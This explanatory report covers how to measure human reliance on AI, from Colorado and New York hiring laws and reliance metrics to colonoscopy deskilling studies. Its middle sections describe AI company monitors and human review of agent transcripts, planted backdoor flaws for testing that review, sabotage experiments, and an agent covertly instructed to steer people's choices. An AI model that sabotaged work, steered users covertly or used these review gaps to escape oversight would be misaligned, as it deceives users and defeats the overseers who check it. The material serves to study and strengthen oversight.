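Colorado's 2024 act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must meet both parts of the wording in the table.

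"De minimis" means too small to matter, and the state had to define how small that was. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, a factor would be de minimis only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". Under the second, a factor would be de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", and officials would consider whether other information had played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopted the second definition, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft therefore defined the new act's exception using "substantial factor", a phrase from the repealed act.

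Colorado's threshold is still low compared with others. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, contrasts it with California's regulations, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business falls outside the California test if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Elm's recruiter might well be such a reviewer. New York's threshold also differs from Colorado's. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The example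 treats that score as requiring disclosure, but a score with equal weight can fall outside the New York law.

Colorado also differs in who has to produce evidence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules the attorney general adopted on November 19. The rules presume material influence if the system produces a score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Elm's recruiter sees every score, so the presumption would apply to all 1,000 decisions. Elm could rebut it with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews candidates and reads their work samples can probably do this if there is evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list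 without looking at anything else cannot.

The Chamber of Commerce attacked an earlier version, which presumed influence only when the output was also "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argues that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection is weaker against a presumption, which only determines who must bring the evidence, and Elm, unlike the applicant, knows how long its recruiter spent on each CV. The adopted wording, which Staney quotes, addresses the Chamber's point by dropping the requirement that the output match the outcome, but this makes the presumption wider. Seeing the score is now enough to trigger it, and a decision that departs from the score is one kind of evidence that can rebut it.

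The August proposals had a more serious gap because both versions excluded tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. If Elm's system summarized each CV in three lines and left out an applicant's nursing license, the recruiter might reject her because of the omission, but the presumption would not apply because the system had produced no score or recommendation.

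At the start of December 2026, nobody had tested any of this in practice, and the adopted rules were not yet final. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over the 2024 act. A court order in that case blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

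### What New York's employers disclosed

Local Law 144 has a longer record. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Those figures can't establish widespread noncompliance. An employer with no audit on its website might not use AI in hiring, or it might use a score but give it no more weight than any other factor, in which case it owes no audit. It might also have emailed its notices to candidates, as the city allows. The 18 audits would be a compliance rate of 90% if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. The researchers named the study after this problem, which they call "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking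 the law or is exempt from it.

The employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and it has good reasons to decide that it isn't. An audit costs money, and publishing one could reveal that the tool favors some groups over others. Elm's lawyers need only write a memo stating that the recruiter weighs three criteria equally, and they don't have to file it anywhere. Elm then publishes nothing, its applicants never learn that a score exists, and nobody outside the company has a reason to ask for the memo. Elm needn't lie, because the recruiter may sincerely believe she weighs the criteria equally.

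The city did little to check such judgments. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. One reason may be that applicants can't easily complain about a system they haven't been told about. Another may be that complaints were misdirected, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 help line did not reach the right place.

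The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The cases were only potential because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing who was covered. Even so, such a large gap shows that the reviews were unreliable, and neither figure is much use as an estimate of how many employers broke the law.

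### Whether a workable line is enough

Courts don't seem to need a precise measure of reliance to settle a single dispute. They decide whether a driver was careless without a unit of carelessness, and a judge could decide whether Elm's recruiter gave one applicant a real review by questioning the recruiter and looking at the records. The CJEU needed no percentage to conclude that a bank that almost always refused low scorers was drawing strongly on the score.

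But that reply holds only if the dispute reaches someone with access to the facts. New York's test is more precise than "draws strongly" or "a principal basis", yet outsiders still couldn't tell which employers it covered. It would probably have helped to require a short statement from every employer that shows its recruiters an AI score, including those that consider themselves exempt, whereas a more precise weighting rule would not have. Colorado's draft rules moved some way in this direction. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a company that couldn't say how its AI had materially influenced a decision would fail the disclosure requirement.

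Shifting the burden of proof also gives organizations a reason to manufacture evidence of human judgment. Elm could have its recruiter type a sentence of "independent reasoning" under each score, or reject an occasional high scorer to create a record of disagreement, just as Birch could add clerks to click "approve".

A workable legal test also provides less information than a measure of risk needs. Colorado's law could cover both an employer whose recruiter follows the score 60% of the time and one whose recruiter follows it 97% of the time, while another employer at 97% could fall outside New York's law because of how it describes its criteria. A list of covered employers would therefore be a poor guide to how much each relies on AI. The evidence companies gather to rebut Colorado's presumption could be more useful, since it would have to address how much time reviewers had and what else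 they looked at.

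## Acceptance, override and whether people catch errors

A person who approves every AI output adds nothing to the decision. An organization where someone signs off on each case can therefore report a low decision share and still rely on AI for nearly everything. Override rates can also mislead, by suggesting that people catch more errors than they do. Birch's clerks change the system's figure on 100 (5%) of the 2,000 larger claims each month. The system gets 40 (2%) of the figures wrong, and the clerks correct only 10 of those. Their other 90 changes are rounding and similar small adjustments to figures that were already right.

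### What agreement leaves out

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's output. Fir, a hypothetical hospital, uses an AI system that marks 1,000 X-rays a month as "fracture" or "no fracture" and gets 950 right. A radiologist who corrects every error and changes nothing else agrees with the AI 95% of the time, and one who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. But a radiologist who overruled the AI on 50 X-rays picked at random would also agree 95% of the time. She would catch two or three of the 50 errors and turn about 47 right answers into wrong ones.

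Agreement also includes cases in which the radiologist would have given the same answer without the AI. Researchers usually get around this by having people answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it.

Switching is only a good idea if the AI is right, so *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes a pair of measures. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells out how to calculate them:

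- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share where the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share where the person ends up right.

Suppose two of Fir's radiologists, Ruiz and Lund, each read the same 1,000 X-rays before seeing the AI's answers, and each gets 900 right. Each disagrees with the AI on 110 X-rays. The AI is right on 80 of these and the radiologist on 30. On another 20, the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake. Both radiologists then see the AI's answers and decide again.

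| Measure | Ruiz | Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Switch fraction | 80 of 110 (73%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 78 of 80 (98%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 28 of 30 (93%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Right final answers | 976 | 940 |

Ruiz and Lund defer to the AI equally often, but Ruiz ends up with more right answers than the AI's 950, and Lund ends up with fewer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research on AI-assisted decisions often conflates reliance with decision quality, and the distinction matters in cases like this.

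Even Ruiz's 93% overstates how often she catches the AI's errors, because relative self-reliance leaves out the 20 X-rays that she and the AI both misread. Including those, she catches 28 of the AI's 50 errors, or 56%. A missed fracture is just as bad for a patient sent home with a broken wrist if Ruiz would have missed it without the AI too.

The terminology isn't settled either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, different schemes call it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". The review also finds limited research on whether the measures are valid across fields. An all-or-nothing version listed in Campagner (2026) gives a score of 1 if both relative measures are perfect and 0 otherwise, so Ruiz and Lund would both get 0.

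When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |AI's advice − initial estimate|

If an adjuster at Alder values a claim at $4,000, sees the system's figure of $5,000 and settles on $4,800, the weight of advice is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. Ignoring the system would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. An adjuster who reacted to the $5,000 by dropping to $3,200 would also score 0.8, because the formula uses absolute values, which ignore the direction of the change. If the adjuster's first estimate matched the system's, the formula would divide by zero. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

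All these measures except agreement need a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. Alder has one because its adjusters work out their own figures first. Birch's clerks see the proposed amount already filled in, so Birch can't calculate a weight of advice.

Elm, the employer whose recruiter follows the AI score 97% of the time, has the same problem but could run an experiment. It could take old applications, randomly attach a high score to some copies and a low score to others, and see how much the recruiter's decisions change. Asking her how much the score influences her would be less informative. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers manipulated the listing prices they showed to real estate agents and undergraduates. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, were swayed as much as the undergraduates. The students admitted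 that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it.

Reliance is harder to measure in conversations with a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there may be no single moment of acceptance, and that a person can adopt part of an answer and reject the rest. They suggest tracking how early suggestions affect later choices, and measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. But the second measure has the same weakness as agreement, because it doesn't show why the person kept the text.

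### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking hard enough for signs that it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice only about 40% of the time. They received either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each type of input, with or without a written explanation.

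Explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and 3.8 points when it was split by input. But they didn't measurably improve how well people caught errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, explanations might have cut the odds of an override by almost a third or raised them by a fifth. The effect of explanations on how readily people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, making people slightly more compliant is enough to raise the overall score. Splitting the advice by input measurably reduced how often people overrode it when it was wrong.

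*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off when explanations included examples. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but they suggest that the examples led people to give up right answers as well as wrong ones. A single score that combined the two effects might have shown no change.

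Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from doing worse with automated help. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI tools. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. However, this result comes from only six readers, and the software was much weaker than current systems.

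In a more recent trial at Anthropic on research decisions, Pistillo and colleagues report that 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favor. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen that option without the agent. If there were only two options and the favored one was picked at random, they would have chosen it about half the time anyway.

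Fir could not work out from any of these percentages how many errors its own radiologists catch. The number depends on the task, the time allowed and how plausible the errors look, so Fir has to measure it on its own X-rays.

### When errors become too rare

Fir could wait for the AI to make mistakes and count how many its radiologists catch. The precision of the result depends on the number of errors, not the number of X-rays. If the true detection rate is *d* and the sample contains *n* errors, the standard error of the estimate is √(*d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *n*). For a radiologist who catches 80% of errors, Fir would need about 62 errors to get within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. As the AI improves, these take longer to collect:

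| AI error rate | Perfect checker's agreement rate | Errors per month | X-rays needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 50 | 1,200 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 99% | 10 | 6,200 | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 | 62,000 | 5 years |

In the last row, a radiologist who judges every AI output correctly and one who accepts every output differ on only one X-ray a month. Fir would probably replace the AI system, and perhaps the radiologist, before it had enough data to tell the two apart.

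These figures also depend on Fir knowing which answers were wrong. Fir learns of some errors when a patient returns in pain, but those that radiologists miss are the most likely to stay hidden. To find the rest, someone would have to reread all the X-rays more accurately than the first time.

For AI companies, Chan and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received. This metric has the same problem, because it can only include defects that someone has discovered. It could also make careful review look harmful, because companies have good reason to review their riskiest code most closely, and that code may contain more defects to begin with.

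### Planting errors

A planted-error test avoids the shortage by inserting known errors into the work stream and counting the ones reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues cite two examples from US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, and only the tester knows the correct results in advance.

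Fir could do something similar with old X-rays whose diagnoses later became certain. If it attached a wrong AI answer to 62 of them and mixed them into the month's work, it would have an estimate in a month instead of five years, and would add about 6% to that month's reading. It would need to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them.

The results depend heavily on which errors Fir plants. If the mistakes were obvious, such as "no fracture" for a clearly broken bone, its radiologists would catch most of them and Fir would learn little. The AI's own past mistakes are more realistic, but Fir only knows about the ones someone noticed, which are probably easier to catch than the ones that got through. Fir would also have to count how often radiologists overrule correct answers, since a radiologist who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

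Reviewers may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think tests with planted errors plausibly overstate detection in real work. Suppose Fir's radiologists normally catch 60% of errors but 95% when a case looks like a test, and they recognize half of the planted cases. The measured rate would be 77.5%, which is 17.5 percentage points higher than their rate in real work.

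This bias should shrink if the planted cases look exactly like real ones. Radiologists who know that any X-ray could be a test, but can't tell which, have a reason to check them all. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A permanent program might therefore improve checking as well as measure it. A one-off test that everyone has heard about would mostly measure how people behave when they know they are being tested.

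### How much AI activity people review

A high detection rate is of little use if reviewers see almost none of the work. At AI companies, automated monitors now do most of the checking on AI agents, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues estimate the size of that selection from Anthropic's published figures.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, or roughly one or two in every thousand, so the total is roughly 50 million to 100 million a week. After automated filtering and an AI-written summary, people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. That is about one in 2,000 of those flagged, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

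These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions were escalated for review. That is a larger share than Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because the two companies may not count the same things.

The figures also cover only dedicated safety review. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug may well read the result, but the figures don't include that. Reviewing more transcripts wouldn't necessarily catch more problems, because 50 well-chosen ones could reveal more than 50,000 picked at random. But when people review only a tiny share, human review depends heavily on which transcripts the monitors choose, and it has little spare capacity. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people needed to read, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years, though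 the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

Ordinary code review may also be getting less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code repositories from 224 organizations with AI projects. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes that used AI. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Bodkin and colleagues tentatively interpret the trend as reviewers paying less attention to each line. The code could also need fewer comments, or AI reviewers could be catching the problems first. A company that reported only the share of changes reviewed would not reveal the drop in comments.

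#### Apollo's proposal

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want AI companies to plant flaws across all their agents' activity and report how many get past both the monitors and the people. A planted flaw could be a code change with a backdoor, a hidden way into the system.

Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, automated filtering passes 30 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognize 24. The reviewers caught 80% of the flaws they saw, but 76 of the original 100 got through. Testing only the reviewers or only the monitors would miss most of these failures.

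Apollo has run tests like this on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one for the human reviewers who come after the monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did little testing of its AI summaries and human reviewers, and OpenAI has not yet set reliability standards for its reviewers.

Apollo also proposes planting flawed recommendations in decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and measuring how often people reject them. This would directly test whether executives who approve an AI's proposals are exercising judgment. But it would be harder to run, because a company makes few such decisions and a year of testing might produce only a handful of results. Executives would also probably resent spending a week on a fictitious deployment.

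Chan and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which an AI system is told to sabotage research, and the company measures the percentage of its attempts that get caught. Unlike a planted flaw, such a system can look for weak points and adapt. But the experiment has to run in an isolated copy of the company's systems to prevent real damage, which makes it less realistic. It also doesn't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

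### Testing whether people understand the work

Planted errors reveal only whether people catch the kinds of mistakes that the testers thought of. Another approach is to test whether reviewers understand the work well enough to notice an unfamiliar mistake. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the minimum understanding that a person needs for meaningful oversight the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It has three components:

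- verification, or finding unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language
- reconstruction, or rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure without the AI's summary
- boundary awareness, or recognizing when to stop and escalate

Strength in one of these skills doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a radiologist at Fir might notice that an AI report contradicts itself but be unable to work out what the X-ray shows.

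Losing the understanding needed to check an AI's output differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. A person may check the output diligently today and still lose that understanding. Checking also requires less than full manual skill. Software developers, for instance, need to know what the code assumes and how it could fail, but they don't have to remember every detail of the programming language. Lin and colleagues recommend testing this understanding without AI assistance, for example by having doctors review patient charts that contain inserted errors.

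They argue that oversight often collapses at a critical point instead of declining steadily, because the AI compensates for missing understanding until something unusual happens. That is plausible, but they present no measurements that show such a point, and their research agenda still includes deciding what counts as understanding. The idea of a critical point could be useful even if the decline is gradual, just as a driving test has a pass mark although drivers don't suddenly become dangerous one point below it.

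#### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues apply this principle to AI companies through comprehension audits, in which researchers have to explain their own work unaided. The auditors first study the work without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice so that it has little time to cram. They spend up to about ninety minutes asking how the work was designed, why the team made its choices and how the work could fail. The team can use AI to find and display material but not to answer. Each important aspect of the work needs at least one person who understands it.

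The team must know the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, but needs only good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure halts any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap.

Auditing a sample can detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, auditors need to check 90 projects to be as confident of finding at least one failure.

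#### Whether auditors can grade understanding

That calculation assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they recognized only half of the failing teams, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. If they wrongly failed 5% of competent teams, a company where every team was competent would still have a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits, which would stop a release unnecessarily.

Other fields grade understanding. Universities hold thesis defenses, and US regulators examine pilots and nuclear operators. But Bodkin and colleagues note that regimes like nuclear licensing cover systems whose principles are well understood. They describe their own grading criteria as immature, and their two worked examples are fictional cases that Claude generated and they edited.

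Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit, and Lin and colleagues do not report testing their threshold. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 hours from company staff. Two auditors would grade each team separately, aiming for at least 90% agreement.

That target is too easy to meet if most teams pass. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The pilot should use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

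Agreement between auditors also wouldn't prove that they were measuring understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff understand their work very well or that the audit can't detect ignorance. The company could test the audit by sending in a few volunteers who had never worked on a project and had spent only an hour with an AI's summary of it, then checking whether the auditors failed them. It could also check whether teams that pass catch more planted flaws than teams that don't.

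## Measuring skill loss: the colonoscopy studies

The most direct medical evidence on skill loss, the decline in unaided performance after working with AI, comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspected growths on the live video.

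### What counts as skill loss

Suppose Fir's radiologists spotted 80% of fractures before the hospital bought its AI system. Two years later the system fails for a week, and they spot 74%. The six-point drop could be due to skill loss or other causes.

Some of the radiologists may have joined recently and trained with the AI from the start, so they would have no unaided skill to lose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, warns that trainees who learn only through AI-assisted work may never become good enough to recognize when the AI is wrong, though it reports no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers. A study that follows experienced doctors won't detect this failure to learn, even though a missed fracture harms the patient just as much whether the doctor lost the skill or never had it.

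Other radiologists may still have the skill but make less effort. People who are used to the AI's help may search less carefully, and the habit could persist for a few days after the AI is turned off. A lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The mix of patients may also have changed. If more of this year's fractures are hairline cracks, a radiologist whose skill hasn't changed will miss more fractures.

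To rule out these explanations, a study needs a baseline from before the AI arrived, unaided trials by the same people afterwards, and a comparison group that worked through the same months without AI. If Fir's detection rate fell by six points and the rate at a similar hospital without AI fell by four, the AI could account for only two points of Fir's decline.

The outcome also has to matter to patients. A good one for colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* that each percentage-point increase in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer that appears after the colonoscopy.

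### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared procedures without AI in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after it. They excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to let the doctors get used to the system.

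The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. They did 1,443 colonoscopies without AI assistance, 795 before the AI was introduced and 648 afterwards.

| Outcome without AI | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures with at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to +0.01) |
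| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | about 0 (−0.03 to +0.03) |

Budzyń and colleagues also express the main result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of procedures with an adenoma divided by the number without, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell. After they adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists, the ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

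If the fall was real, and if the link with later cancer also holds when a doctor's own rate changes, the risk of a later cancer would rise by about a fifth (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.2). Zhang and colleagues put that risk at about one case per 1,000 patients a year, so it would rise to about 1.2 cases. Although small for one patient, that increase would be large across a national health service.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds genuine skill loss hard to reconcile with the other two outcomes, which didn't fall significantly. But the study was too small to settle whether either one fell, which weakens the objection. Adenomas per procedure dropped by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

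### What else could have lowered the rate

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients with symptoms from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

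Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggests that the extra work may explain the result. Tired or hurried doctors do miss things, but the count covers only diagnostic procedures. Some of these presumably replaced the suspended screening procedures, so the total workload may have grown much less than the count did.

The new patients seem a more serious problem. People from further down a waiting list may have milder complaints and fewer adenomas to find. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas become much more common with age. The share of men rose, which should have raised detection. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, so those two differences don't account for the fall. But the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from more than a third of the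 records. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She adds that the paper is unclear about whether patients came on AI-off days purely by chance.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same AI device raised adenoma detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the doctors' skill had been the same as in the autumn, a gain of that size would have put the detection rate with AI at about 34%. The actual rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse by more than the AI could make up for, the AI may have done little at these centers, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first kind of explanation. They suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors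 in the comparison group worse.

The centers also differed a great deal. The published counts give these rates:

| Center | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.9 points |

The two centers that started highest fell furthest. This could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. Without Center 3, the overall fall would be from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could explain. Removing the most striking center after seeing the results is unfair to any study, but it shows how much the overall result depends on one center. The split by the endoscopists' sex is just as lopsided, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2%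 to 22.4% for the 14 men.

The study also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long an endoscopist takes to pull the camera back out. Endoscopists do most of their searching during withdrawal, and those who take longer tend to find more. If the doctors withdrew the camera faster on AI-off days, that would point to haste or reduced effort.

It is also hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas, because they kept practicing without AI. In the procedures the study analyzed, each endoscopist did an average of 42 without AI in the first period, then 34 without AI and 39 with it in the second. Unaided practice therefore fell by less than a fifth over three months, among people who had been doing colonoscopies for decades. It is more likely that they changed how they searched. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less over the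 image when AI was marking polyps. But the experiment recorded them while the AI was running, so it doesn't show whether the narrower search continues once the AI is off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist who can count on the AI to flag growths may focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. One skill would then decline while others improved, but a detection rate would measure only the decline. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. The distinction is reasonable, but the study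 did not measure the skills that might have improved.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating". News coverage has been less careful. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that the study shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, although the article also quotes Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, on the need for more research. Mori and colleagues in Norway had published such research two weeks before the article first appeared.

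### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six counted as experienced because they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

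The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or larger. Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs. before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

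Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, and in the raw figures they appear to have kept more than half of that gain, mostly because the better detectors supplied most of the data in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase, and none of the three was a high detector at that point. If all seven had done the same share of the procedures as in the first phase, the last figure would have been about 30%. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for these differences between doctors.

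The lack of change in the inexperienced group may still hide a problem. Their procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. If they would have improved without the AI, they missed some learning. But they may already have reached a plateau. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a group of trainees who never used AI, which the trial didn't have.

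Another weakness in the result for the experienced doctors is that they may have had the AI running for about 180 procedures each and paid it little attention. They found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists disliked the alerts, especially the sound. If the doctors did mostly ignore the AI, they adopted it but hardly relied on it, and there would be no reason to expect skill loss. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how much the doctors relied on the AI's markings.

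### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, even though only one found a significant fall. Their confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89, so a true fall of roughly two to five points from 28% would fit both. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least as wide as the one between 0.69 and 0.93 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, since 0.69 lies outside its interval.

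The Polish and Norwegian studies also counted different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory. The Norwegian rate excludes anything under 5 millimeters, is based on the endoscopist's estimate of size, and includes polyps that aren't adenomas. If doctors who are used to AI start to overlook mainly tiny growths, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate wouldn't. Such a decline might do patients little harm, because tiny growths seldom become dangerous.

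Pedersen and colleagues emphasize that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect in Poland may therefore fade once the AI is gone. A fading effect would look more like reduced effort than lost skill.

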